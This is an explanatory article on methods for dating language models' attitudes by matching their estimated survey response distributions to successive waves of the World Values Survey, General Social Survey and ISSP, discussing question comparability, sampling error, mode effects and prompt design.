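# Using repeated values surveys to find which era a language model's attitudes resemble

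## The question and the surveys behind it

Attitudes to religion, gender, work and government change over time, and pollsters have tracked some of that change by asking the public the same questions for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer those questions too, so researchers can compare a model's answers with the public's answers in each survey year and find the year that matches most closely. This method, called era-matching, gives a date for the attitudes in a model's output, though factors other than time can also produce such a date.

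Canadian views on abortion shifted markedly between surveys in 1999 and 2022. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, to estimate how Canadians would have answered in each year. It gave much the same estimate both times, so the estimate could not be accurate for both years. This raises the question of which year it fits better.

Answers to a French question from the same work changed a lot in ten years. Interviewers asked people whether they agreed that the public worries too much about the future of the environment and too little about jobs and the cost of living. In 2010, 16.5% of French respondents strongly agreed and 30.0% agreed. By 2020 those shares had fallen to 3.0% and 14.4%, and the most common answer had changed from "agree" to "disagree". A question's response distribution is the share of people who chose each answer option,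 and era-matching compares these distributions.

### Surveys that repeat their questions

Era-matching needs a repeated cross-section, a survey in which interviewers ask a new sample of people the same questions each time. In a panel, they return to the same people. A repeated cross-section can show that public attitudes changed, but it cannot show directly whether individuals changed their minds or younger people with different views replaced older people who died.

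Most of the work on dating language models' attitudes uses the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. It has covered more than 120 countries since then, according to its organisers' call for new investigators (World Values Survey, 2025). Interviews are mostly face to face, and academic social scientists in each country supervise them (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). The survey runs in waves, which are rounds of fieldwork that can last several years. National teams raise their own money, which helps explain why they do not all do their fieldwork at the same time.

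Wave 7, the latest with public data, covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, counted more than 50 language versions of its questionnaire. When a question is repeated from an earlier wave, the national teams reuse the earlier translation, so changes in the answers are less likely to come from changes in the wording. Although the wave is labelled "2017–2022", the organisers closed it in April 2024 with an update that added Indian data from 2023, according to *New dataset versions*, a notice from the European Values Study, a sister survey that shares a core of questions with the WVS.

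Wave 8 started in January 2024, with Canada and Thailand first. The organisers plan to reach more than 80 countries by the end of 2026, and national investigators see the data before the public does. In October 2026 Saha and colleagues noted that no public release had appeared, so comparisons currently stop at wave 7. A model released in 2026 whose answers resemble the public of 2025 would still match wave 7 most closely. In 2026, "closest to the most recent wave" therefore means closest to what people thought roughly four to nine years earlier.

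The General Social Survey (GSS) covers only the United States, but its rounds are much closer together. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and in even-numbered years after that, except for a round in 2021 during the pandemic. NORC aimed for 1,500 adults a round at first, and for two samples of that size from 1994. It regularly repeats a core of questions on topics such as gender roles, gun control and confidence in institutions, though it dropped a notable number of them after 1994.

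NORC generally keeps the wording of a repeated question the same, but it has changed how it interviews people and whom it can interview. Until 2004 the survey included only people who could be interviewed in English, and since 2006 it has included Spanish speakers. Interviews were mainly face to face until the 2021 round, which moved to the web with some telephone interviews. The 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed all three methods. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that differences between these three rounds and the earlier trend may come from real change, the new methods, or both. This makes era-matching harder because the uncertainty affects the recent data needed to decide whether a model is up to date or a few years behind.

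The newest GSS data are from 2024, in Release 3a, which NORC's *Terms and conditions* dates to 2026. The fieldwork period for the next round was April through November 2026, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Sociology Professor to Add Questions to 2026 General Social Survey* (2026). NORC archives its data about six months after collection ends, so the 2026 answers will probably be available around the middle of 2027.

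The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), the source of the French question above, covers one topic each year. Research organisations in Australia, Germany, Great Britain and the United States founded it, and 58 countries have taken part. Each year the members agree on a module of about 60 questions and add it to their own national surveys, which in the United States means the GSS. A topic returns about once a decade, with many of the same questions. The data take a long time to appear because the archive has to harmonise them across many countries. *International Social Survey Programme*, from GESIS, the German institute that distributes the files, schedules the first data from the 2027 module for April 2029.

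| Survey | Who answers | Rounds to match against | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | National samples, 66 countries and regions in wave 7 | Seven waves since 1981; the last five ran 1995–1998, 1999–2004, 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022 | Wave 8 (2024–2026), not public as of October 2026 |
| GSS | Adults in US households | 1972 to 2024, nearly yearly at first, now every second year | 2026 round |
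| ISSP | National samples in member countries | By topic, from 1985; for example, family and gender roles in 1988, 1994, 2002, 2012 and 2022 | One module a year, with a lag of about two years |

The gaps between survey rounds limit how precisely a model's attitudes can be matched to an era. With the GSS, it is at least meaningful to say that they resemble 1994 rather than 1998, but an ISSP topic may have no round between 2012 and 2022.

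### From groups to countries to years

Researchers first compared models with surveys to find out which people a model resembles, not which era. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models. For each question they recorded the probability the model placed on each answer option, which gave them a distribution they could compare with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. In the same year, as Liu and colleagues recount, Durmus and others extended the comparison to whole countries.

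A model's answers can be compared with those of a population from an earlier year, as long as both sets of answers have the same form. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in 2025, using 75 questions shared by waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS). They also changed how the model answers by asking it to write a percentage for each option (a stated distribution) instead of reading its internal probabilities.

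Two more comparisons followed in autumn 2026. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) placed 40 countries, and four models' estimates of them, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map reduces a society's values to two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational and one from survival to self-expression. Saha and colleagues instead worked with individual questions, building 10,360 pairs that each held one country's answers to one question in an older and a newer year. The 2025 study found models closest to the latest wave, but both 2026 studies found signs that models lag behind it.

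### How training could date a model's attitudes

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage could pull its attitudes towards a different time. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and so picks up how often people express different opinions. People wrote that text over many years, so it contains older attitudes as well as newer ones, but mobile internet and social media have made recent writing far easier to collect. In later training, developers adjust the model towards answers that present-day human annotators prefer. Liu and colleagues conjecture that both the recent web data and the annotators could bring a model close to current opinion. Their comparison cannot separate the two stages, because all of their models had been through the later training.

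There is firmer evidence that later training can change which group a model resembles within a single period. Santurkar and colleagues scored similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The OpenAI model davinci, which had only pretraining, scored almost the same with very conservative Americans (0.772) as with very liberal ones (0.768). The model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711, so it matched both groups less well but was clearly closer to the liberals. If feedback can change which group a model resembles, it could plausibly change which year it resembles too, but testing that would require comparisons with groups from more than one period.

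"The model's attitudes" is shorthand for the pattern of views in a model's answers, and using it does not require the model to hold opinions. Santurkar and colleagues say they do not think models have opinions of their own, and that the answers reflect the views of the people involved in making the models.

### Why people want to know

The question matters partly for a practical reason. Social scientists have begun to use models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, a use that both Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues mention. If a model standing in for today's public reproduces the public of 2005, the simulated survey will be wrong, and the error will be hard to notice because every answer will look like something a real person might say. Daryani and colleagues are also concerned about how models portray societies. They argue that treating a society as unchanging encourages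 people to see what was true of it at one moment as part of its nature.

Other reasons depend on what one thinks a model ought to do. Liu and colleagues suppose that models should reflect contemporary human opinion. They consider time because people's views change as their conditions change. Someone who consults a model on a subjective question would then want its answer to reflect current views.

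Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the opposite worry in *ProgressGym*. They argue that human feedback carries the biases and moral blind spots of its time, including some that nobody alive can yet identify. Because models now talk with enormous numbers of people and can shift what those people believe, a model that has learned present values may pass them back to the public and help to entrench them. They call this value lock-in, and say it would obstruct moral progress such as the kind that led to the abolition of slavery.

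To study this, they gathered 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained 18 historical models on it, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries. These models simulate people from each century, and other models learn from them. One test measures whether a model can follow values as they change from century to century. A harder one measures whether it can predict how they will change next. A third lets the model and the simulated people influence each other, to see whether the model speeds up or holds back the changes that history records.

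Both groups would fault a model that matches an old wave, since Qiu and colleagues also consider not falling too far behind a precondition of progress. They disagree about a model that matches the newest wave. Liu and colleagues would consider it successful, but Qiu and colleagues hold that merely following values as they evolve still tends to reinforce the status quo, so even a perfect match with the present would not solve the problem they raise. Era-matching can identify the date a model's attitudes resemble, but judging that result requires a separate standard. Santurkar and colleagues similarly offered their own scores as a probe, not as a target for developers to maximise.

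### Year, place and generation

Suppose a model's answers about abortion most closely match those of Canadians in 1999. The model may have picked up the attitudes of that time. It may instead reflect another country whose public today thinks much as Canadians did then. Or it may resemble older Canadians of 2022, who formed their views decades ago and have kept them. In all three cases, comparing the model's answers with successive Canadian surveys would give 1999 as the closest match.

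Which year, place and generation a model's attitudes most resemble are separate questions that need different data. Finding the year means comparing the model with the same country at different times. Checking the place requires data from other countries in the same wave, and checking the generation requires splitting a sample by year of birth. Liu and colleagues found that models were much closer to some countries in wave 7, including the United States, than to others, such as Egypt and Myanmar. Santurkar and colleagues also found differences by age, with people over 65 among the groups that the models of 2023 matched worst.

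## Choosing questions and waves that can be compared

Matching a model to an era depends on questions that interviewers asked with the same wording and answer options in every wave. There are usually fewer such questions the further back the comparison goes.

In the WVS, covering more waves sharply reduces the number of usable questions. The wave 7 questionnaire has 259 questions. Liu and colleagues removed those that do not suit a language model, such as questions about the respondent's past twelve months, factual questions about the United Nations and questions that only make sense for someone with a nationality. They kept 144 questions for wave 7 alone but could use only 75 across waves 5 to 7. Adding wave 4 would have moved the starting point from 2005 back to 1999 but left only 48 questions.

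Daryani and colleagues used far fewer questions but went back to wave 4. They chose the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which cover God, abortion, homosexuality, national pride, respect for authority, happiness, trust, petitions, national goals and the qualities children should learn. The question about children gives four scores, so there are thirteen components in total. With so few questions, a problem in one can noticeably move a country's position.

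Saha and colleagues took any question with a consistent, ordered scale that recurred in at least two waves, without requiring a common set of questions, and paired its oldest available year with its newest. This gave them 408 questions, but the years differ from pair to pair. About two thirds of the questions come from the ISSP, where the newest year in their data is 2022 for gender roles, 2016 for the role of government and 2013 for national identity. A model that matched the newest year on every topic would be matching the attitudes of publics surveyed up to nine years apart.

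| | Liu and colleagues | Daryani and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | WVS waves 5–7 | WVS waves 4–7 | WVS waves 3–7; ISSP 1985–2022 |
| Questions | 75 | 10 (13 components) | 408 |
| Countries | Those the model fits acceptably in wave 7 | 40, each with at least three waves | 72 |
| Respondents | More than 1,000 per country | 841 to 4,078 per country and wave | At least 500 per question, country and wave |
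| Survey weights | No | Yes | Yes |

### Which countries to include

The average across countries can change between waves because different countries took part, even if no one's attitudes changed. In the sample that Daryani and colleagues used, 14 countries have data from all four waves and 26 from three. Canada, Indonesia, Iran, Serbia and Vietnam have no wave 6 data, while Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and three others have none from wave 5. An average of all the available countries in each wave would therefore lose Canada and gain Nigeria between waves 5 and 6. Daryani and colleagues avoided this by comparing each country only with its own past, which gave them 134 combinations of country and wave.

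Some questions are also missing from certain waves within a country. Interviewers in Egypt, for example, did not ask about homosexuality in every wave, and a score that included the question only when it was available would jump even if attitudes had not changed. Daryani and colleagues therefore kept a component for a country only if, in every wave, more than half of the respondents there had answered it. They scored the model on the same components. Nine countries lost at least one component, and Iraq kept only eight of the thirteen.

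They kept those nine countries because the gaps were concentrated on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Excluding them would have biased the sample towards places where people can discuss such things with an interviewer. Keeping them means that Egypt's position is calculated from ten components, without those on God, abortion or homosexuality. It is comparable with Egypt's own past, but less comparable with Germany's position, which uses all thirteen.

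The way Liu and colleagues chose countries is harder to defend. They took the worldwide average of human answers as a benchmark and measured how well it matched each country in wave 7. They included a country in the comparison across time only if the model's score for it was within 0.02 of that benchmark, and they excluded three models that had fewer than five such countries. They therefore used wave 7 data to choose the countries for a test of whether wave 7 fits best. This tends to exclude countries whose older opinions the model reproduced well but whose recent opinions it missed, which biases the test toward wave 7 without guaranteeing that result. Selecting countries by survey coverage alone, as Daryani and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

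### Questions whose answers changed

A question can help date a model only if the public's answers to it changed over time. Suppose 60% of a country agreed with a statement in 2006, 61% in 2012 and 60% in 2018, and a model's figure is 70%. The nearest wave is 2012, but only by one point, and a different sample of respondents could easily have made another year the nearest.

Saha and colleagues used the normalised Wasserstein distance to measure how much the answers changed in each of their pairs. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

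| Change between the oldest and newest year | Distance | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.03 or less | 2,607 | 25% |
| Moderate | Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| Strong | 0.10 to below 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

A quarter of the pairs are therefore almost useless for dating, and only about a fifth show at least a strong change. Each pair spans the longest period available, so neighbouring waves will usually differ by less.

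Whole countries can also be uninformative because their attitudes changed too little. Daryani and colleagues set a minimum of 0.13 map units of movement per decade. For scale, the average country sits 0.40 units from the centre of the map. They excluded Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, which fell below the minimum, and based their dating on the other 36 countries. The exact cut-off matters because the Netherlands, Singapore, Uruguay and Peru cleared it by 0.003 or less, and raising it to 0.16 would have classed eight more countries as stable.

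Even if a country's opinion has moved, it can later turn back, leaving the country in nearly the same position in two different waves. A model at that position matches both. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries with such reversals: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. When researchers find the nearest wave for one of these countries, they need to check how close the second-best wave came.

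### Why the most common answer is not enough

Comparing the model's answer with only each year's most common answer would be simpler, but it would miss most of the change. Saha and colleagues found that 68.2% of the pairs whose distribution had shifted kept the same most common answer.

In Bangladesh, for example, 70.1% of respondents in 1996 said that army rule was a very bad way to govern. By 2018 that share had fallen to 38.9%, while the share calling it very good or fairly good had risen from 6.8% to 39.0%. "Very bad" was still the most common single answer. The distance between the two distributions, calculated from these percentages, is about 0.25, which puts the change in the top class.

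The opposite error also occurs, when the most common answer changes but the distribution barely does. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" to "strong". The share saying "strong" had risen by only 1.2 points, and the distance was 0.024, within the stable range. The most common answer changed in 8.5% of stable pairs. Comparing full distributions avoids both errors.

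### How much change a sample can detect

Each survey percentage comes from a sample, so two waves will differ slightly even if public opinion has not changed. For two independent samples of sizes n₁ and n₂, and a true share p in both, the standard error of the difference is √(p(1−p)/n₁ + p(1−p)/n₂). With 1,000 respondents in each wave and opinion near 50%, this is 2.24 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96, for the usual 95% level, gives 4.4 points, and a change smaller than that is hard to tell from chance.

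That figure assumes that every adult had the same independent chance of selection. Survey organisations often interview several people in the same area and weight some respondents more heavily than others, both of which usually make estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which the variance increases as a result, so with a design effect of 2, 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 500 independent ones. The next table applies the formula to several sample sizes, using assumed design effects for illustration.

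| Respondents per wave | Simple random sample | Design effect 1.5 | Design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points | 7.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 3.8 points | 4.4 points |

The first row is the minimum that Saha and colleagues allowed. The last row is roughly right for a core GSS question in a round of 3,000 people, because not everyone answers every question. NORC's *Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* for the 2021 round explains that the questionnaire has three versions, called ballots, and most core questions appear on only two of them. The sample size to use is the number of people who answered the question, which can be well below the number surveyed.

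Sampling error can also put a question in the wrong class of change. For a question with two options, a distance of 0.03 is a change of three points. If opinion were evenly split and had not changed, two simple random samples of 1,000 would still differ by more than three points about 18% of the time, and two samples of 500 about 34% of the time. Some of the pairs that Saha and colleagues class as moderate may therefore reflect no real change. Anyone who keeps only the questions on which opinion changed should set the threshold above the sampling error, or the selection will favour questions whose samples differed by chance.

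Using many questions helps because some of the errors cancel out. They cancel less than the number of questions suggests, since the same people answered all of them. If a sample contains too many religious people, its results on abortion, God and obedience will all be off together. A good way to allow for this is to resample whole respondents, repeat the calculation many times and see how much the result varies. Daryani and colleagues did this for each country's path across the map. After a further check, they could not classify the shape of the path for 20 of the 40 countries.

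### Whether to use the survey weights

Surveys reach some groups more easily than others, and weights correct for this by counting respondents from under-represented groups more heavily. Liu and colleagues instead counted all respondents equally.

Weighting the survey answers may make little difference. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared weighted and unweighted answers to 10 GSS questions and 16 from wave 7 of the WVS. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions, was at most 0.0003. That was negligible next to the language-model errors they studied, which ranged from 0.04 to 0.38.

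Era-matching needs finer distinctions, though. On this measure, 0.0003 is about the gap between a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split, or two percentage points. That is most of the three points that separate a stable two-option question from a moderate one. If weighting shifts every wave by the same amount, much of the effect will cancel out, but Chen and colleagues did not test that. Since the weights come with the data, there is little reason to leave them out.

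Researchers using the GSS should also take every year from the cumulative file. The separate 2024 file contains 677 extra respondents from an online panel, whom NORC added to increase the number of Hispanic, Black and Asian American participants. The cumulative file leaves them out.

### Changes in wording

Some apparent changes in opinion come from changes in the questionnaire. In wave 4 of the WVS, the second option on the happiness question was "quite happy", and from wave 5 it was "rather happy". The question about children changed more. Respondents choose up to five qualities from a list, which had ten entries in waves 4 and 5. Wave 6 added "self-expression", and wave 7 replaced it with "good manners". Someone who picks good manners has one fewer choice left for obedience or independence, so support for those can fall without any change in how people want to raise children. The changes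 to the list affect four of the thirteen components that Daryani and colleagues used. They showed the models the list from the relevant wave, which keeps each comparison fair, but the human trend still has a break.

When the ISSP returns to a topic, at least two thirds of the module must repeat earlier questions, according to NORC, and the rest can be new. In the GSS, a variable name ending in Y usually marks an alternative wording that NORC gave to part of the sample as an experiment. Combining answers to the two wordings could make attitudes appear to change when they did not.

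### The General Social Survey's move to the web

The largest break in the GSS came in the 2021 round, fielded from December 2020 to May 2021, when the survey switched from mainly face-to-face interviews to the web. The 2022 and 2024 rounds used both modes, and NORC randomly assigned people to be offered one or the other first.

People sometimes answer survey questions differently online than they would with an interviewer. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS*, a preliminary check of 163 variables, compared web and interview answers after adjusting for age, education, race and other characteristics. It listed 23 variables as likely to be affected by the survey method and 21 more as needing investigation. Web respondents expressed less confidence in Congress, education and medicine, reported much less religious activity and belief, and gave more extreme answers about women in the workplace.

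NORC points out that these differences are not a clean measure of the method's effect, because people who respond online may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. But the differences are a serious problem for dating a model's attitudes. Suppose a model accurately reproduces the level of religiosity that Americans would report in face-to-face interviews today. If web answers make the public of 2021 to 2024 look less religious, the model may match 2018 better and seem several years out of date. The web answers could be more honest, since some people may exaggerate their religious activity to an interviewer, but they would still not be equivalent to the earlier answers.

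Even a small effect can matter. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026) reviewed experiments comparing survey methods and found that most effects were below 0.2 standard deviations. Larger effects were more common when only one method involved an interviewer, when people read the question in one method and heard it in the other, or when the topic was sensitive. The GSS change meets the first two conditions for every question that moved to the web. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, 0.2 standard deviations is ten percentage points, more than twice the sampling error for 1,000 respondents per wave.

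*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a preprint, compares web and interview answers more directly with the earlier trend, using 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. It weights the two groups separately to give them the same demographic profile. The face-to-face and telephone answers were closer to those of 2016–2018 on 70% of the questions, and the web answers were closer on 30%. This supports the view that the new method created part of the apparent change, but it does not show that the interview answers are right, because opinion may really have changed since 2018.

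Changes in presentation can also affect comparability. When asking about the ideal number of children, interviewers record "as many as you want" only if the respondent volunteers it, whereas the web version shows it as an option. NORC considers it reasonable to combine questions shown in a grid with the same questions shown separately, but advises caution about combining versions that treat volunteered answers differently.

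A practical check is to repeat the match without the 44 flagged variables, leaving questions that NORC rated as less likely to be sensitive to the survey method, such as those on the death penalty, gun permits and premarital sex. If the matched date changes, the move to the web may have produced the original date.

### Whether the scales mean the same thing everywhere

People in different countries or periods may understand a question differently even when its wording is identical. This matters most for scores that combine several questions, such as positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

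Alemán and Woods tested these scores in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016). If a scale measures the same thing in every country, its questions should relate to one another in similar ways everywhere, and people with the same underlying values should tend to give the same answers. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. Alemán and Woods found that it held only among a few wealthy democracies, and they doubted that researchers could compare the scores more widely.

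Welzel and Inglehart, who developed the map, replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that theory defines which components belong in the index, so the components do not need to correlate in the same way within each country. They considered it a better test to check whether a country's overall score correlates with what theory predicts, such as democracy.

In *Non-invariance?* (2021), Welzel and three colleagues added an arithmetical reason why different correlations don't prove that people understand a question differently. If nearly everyone in a country chooses 1 on a ten-point scale for whether homosexuality is justifiable, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything else, even if people there understand the question exactly as people elsewhere do.

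That argument weakens Alemán and Woods's inference, but it does not show that people understand the questions in the same way. The link with democracy is also better evidence for large differences between countries than for the small changes within a country that era-matching relies on. Comparing a country with its own past avoids much of the dispute, though a question about respect for authority, for example, could mean something different after a change of regime.

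Daryani and colleagues found one case where the choice of scale mattered. They identified seven countries whose values may have reversed direction and checked each against separate indices that Welzel had built from WVS questions. Six countries' paths also bent on his indices, but Vietnam's was almost straight, so they reclassified it as ambiguous. Saha and colleagues compare questions one at a time, which avoids the problem of combining them, but they still have to assume that each question kept its meaning between the two years.

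## Asking the model: its own answer or its estimate of other people's

After choosing the questions and survey waves, a researcher has to choose between two kinds of prompt. An own-answer prompt asks the model whether abortion is justifiable, while a population-estimate prompt asks it how Canadians would answer that question. These prompts measure different things, and a model's answers to them can differ, just as a person can support abortion while knowing that most of their neighbours oppose it.

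The meaning of the closest-matching year depends on which question the model is asked. If a model's own answers come closest to those of Canadians in 1999, it expresses views that resemble those of that time. If its estimate of Canadians' answers comes closest to 1999, its picture of Canada is outdated, but its own answers could still match 2022 or no year. An estimate can be checked against what people said in the survey, though the model's training text may have included published survey results. A model's own answer isn't wrong in this sense just because it differs from the public's.

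### What the published comparisons asked

All three era-matching comparisons used prompts that told the model to estimate a population's answers. Daryani and colleagues described a group of people, gave the survey question and told the model, "Estimate the distribution of answers across that population." Saha and colleagues told the model to "estimate the distribution of responses among people in this country and time period" instead of choosing one answer.

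The study by Liu and colleagues is harder to classify. They wanted to know whose opinions models reflect, and they call the output the model's opinion distribution, but their prompt told the model to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". The prompt named no country, so the result is an estimate of how people in general would answer, which Liu and colleagues then compared with individual countries. They conjecture that present-day annotators pull models towards recent opinion. This would explain recent-looking opinions in a model's own answers more directly than in its estimates of what other people think.

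The published dates therefore describe how models picture the public. Nobody in these three studies dated a model's own attitudes.

Other work uses own-answer prompts, but only to compare models with groups or countries in a single period. In their basic set-up, Santurkar and colleagues gave the model a poll question and its options without naming any group. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked models to rate the importance of family in human life from 1 to 4. He compared the answers only with wave 7 of the WVS, so the comparison can't show which era they most resemble.

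Persona prompts fall somewhere between the two kinds. The researcher tells the model to answer as a particular sort of person, such as a German or a retired Democrat. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, lists many studies that do this. The model answers in the first person, but its answers still show how it pictures a group, one imagined member at a time. So for era-matching, persona prompts belong with the population-estimate prompts.

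Which prompt to use depends on why someone wants the date. A social scientist who plans to replace survey respondents with a model should use a population-estimate prompt, which tests whether the model's estimates of public opinion are current. Someone worried, as Qiu and colleagues are, that models pass old or present values on to their users needs the model's own answers, because a person who asks a chatbot for advice on raising a child gets something closer to those than to an estimate of national opinion.

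### Refusals and reworded questions

Own-answer prompts are harder to use because models may decline to give an opinion or point out that they have no personal life. Libovický dropped questions about income, health and personal experience for this reason, and changed "your life" to "human life" in those he kept.

The change makes refusals less likely, but the model then answers a different question from the one people answered. Someone may say that religion matters little in their own life but a great deal in human life generally. If the new wording raises a model's rating of religion in the same way, that alone could make its answers best match a survey wave from a decade earlier in a country that has become less religious.

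Population-estimate prompts largely avoid this problem, since the model can answer the original question while attributing the answer to other people, but refusals still occur. Daryani and colleagues discarded refused, empty or badly formed answers and asked again until they had ten usable answers to each question. This leaves no gaps in the data, but the results cover only the times the model complied. If a model often refuses to estimate attitudes to homosexuality in one country, the answers it does give may be unusual. Refusals to each question are worth counting, just as survey organisations count people who decline to answer.

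### Three ways to get a distribution

Era-matching compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of the public's answers, so a single answer is not enough. Researchers have three main ways to get a distribution from a model.

The first method uses token probabilities. A model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, reads the probabilities of the option labels, such as "1" to "4", and scales them to add up to one. This takes only one run, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often do not provide for commercial models. Liu and colleagues note from earlier work that the resulting distributions are also usually much more concentrated than human ones, with most of the probability on a few options. The most probable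 label also does not always match the answer the model gives in a full reply, according to a study cited by Ma and colleagues.

The second way is repeated sampling, in which the researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and counts the answers. In a quicker version, the researcher asks the model to write 30 answers at once, as a string of digits. Thirty answers are very few for dating a model's attitudes. If the draws were independent and the true share were 50%, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 100 draws the margin would still be about 10 points, and changes between survey waves are often smaller than that.

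Researchers also disagree about what repeated samples represent. Libovický treats each conversation with the model as comparable to one survey respondent, drawing on the idea that a language model contains many possible speakers, one of whom appears in each conversation. Daryani and colleagues reject sampling for their purpose because variation between a model's replies does not necessarily correspond to variation between people. Suppose a model correctly judges that 60% of a country would choose "agree". Asked for the most likely answer, it might say "agree" every time. This would show that the model is consistent, but treating each reply as a respondent would wrongly suggest that the whole country agrees.

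The third way is a stated distribution, in which the model writes the percentages itself. This works with any model that can produce text, and it suits questions that allow more than one answer. For the WVS question about which qualities children should learn, Daryani and colleagues asked the model what percentage of people would name each quality. Because respondents can choose up to five, the percentages could total as much as 500. For the question about national goals, where people pick a first and a second priority from four, the model gave a probability for each of the twelve ordered pairs.

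All three era-matching comparisons used stated distributions, and all three cite *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) to support that choice. The paper compared token probabilities, sequences of sampled answers and stated distributions. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, stated distributions came closest to human distributions, and models were better at describing a group's opinions than at imitating its members.

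That finding is a good reason to use stated distributions for population estimates, but it doesn't settle how to obtain a model's own answers. Asking a model what percentage of itself agrees with a statement makes little sense, so an own-answer prompt generally has to use token probabilities or repeated sampling. The finding also concerns overall accuracy, and the most accurate of the three methods can still have errors that bias results towards some survey years.

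### Naming the country and the year

A population-estimate prompt must specify whose answers the model should estimate. Daryani and colleagues tested three versions that differ only in the sentence before the question.

| Condition | Population described | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No country or year | "A population of adults" | A baseline showing what the model assumes when told nothing |
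| Country only | Adults living in, for example, Argentina | Finding the nearest wave |
| Country and year | Adults living in Argentina in 2017 | Testing whether the model can follow change over time |

The baseline leaves out the question on national pride, which cannot be asked without a nation, so it uses twelve components instead of thirteen.

The baseline is useful because an answer that barely changes when the prompt names a country gives us little information about that country. For all four models, the estimates for Argentina, Uruguay and a few other countries were close to the baseline. For GPT-5.5, naming Argentina moved the estimate by only 0.073 map units, compared with 0.486 for the average country. GPT-5.5 might have learned that Argentina is close to its general picture of humanity, or it might be defaulting to that picture. If it is defaulting, the nearest Argentine wave is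 just the one closest to the baseline.

The three studies used different prompts to date the models' attitudes. Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues named the country but no year. Liu and colleagues' default prompt named neither, which makes it most like the baseline condition, and their comparison across waves appears to use the answers to that prompt. In their study, "closest to the latest wave" therefore means that a general picture of people resembled recent national publics, whereas in the other two it describes a picture of the particular country. This difference is one reason not to treat the three results as measurements of the same thing.

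| | Liu and colleagues | Daryani and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose answers the model estimates | People in general | Adults in a named country | People in a named country |
| Year in the prompt used for dating | None | None | None |
| Examples of the answer format | Five | One | None |
| Answers per question | One, with randomness off where possible | Average of ten | One, with randomness off |

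Format examples can bias a model's answers. Daryani and colleagues used a question about eating breakfast, with shares of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and told the model to ignore the numbers. Those shares are nearly even, so a model that copied them even slightly would spread its answers more evenly, which can produce a false date.

### How much the answers depend on the asking

Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers even when they would make no difference to a careful reader. Ma and colleagues describe how researchers test for this by reversing or shuffling the answer options, paraphrasing the question, swapping letters within words, adding other typing errors, or changing the question from the second person to the third. Some of these changes, such as reordering the options, can also influence people's answers, but a few misspelled words should rarely change anyone's opinion.

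Saha and colleagues measured the effect of rewording the instruction on the same scale as changes in public opinion. They gave 300 of their pairs to Llama-3.3-70B with three different instructions. The original was to give the distribution of responses in a country. The alternatives were to estimate the results of a nationally representative survey and to estimate the answers of 100 adults. The survey question and answer options stayed the same.

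The new instructions moved the predictions by average normalised Wasserstein distances of 0.069 and 0.060, or six to seven percentage points on a question with two options. These distances are in the middle of the range that the paper classes as moderate change in public opinion, which contains more than half of its pairs. Rewording the instruction therefore moved the model's answer about as far as public opinion typically moved between the oldest and newest surveys. Repeating the original prompt moved it by only 0.0026, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the difference.

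The study's broader findings held under all three instructions. For example, the model still underestimated change and was still less accurate when opinion had changed a lot. But these checks did not cover which survey year came closest to the undated answer. That result is the most sensitive to a shift of this size, because two neighbouring waves are often less than 0.06 apart.

The language of the prompt also matters. When Liu and colleagues translated their default prompt from English into Chinese, the average similarity between the models and the Chinese public rose from 0.812 to 0.837, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Using German raised the figure for Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. Both gains are at least as large as the 0.02 margin the study used to select countries for its comparison across time.

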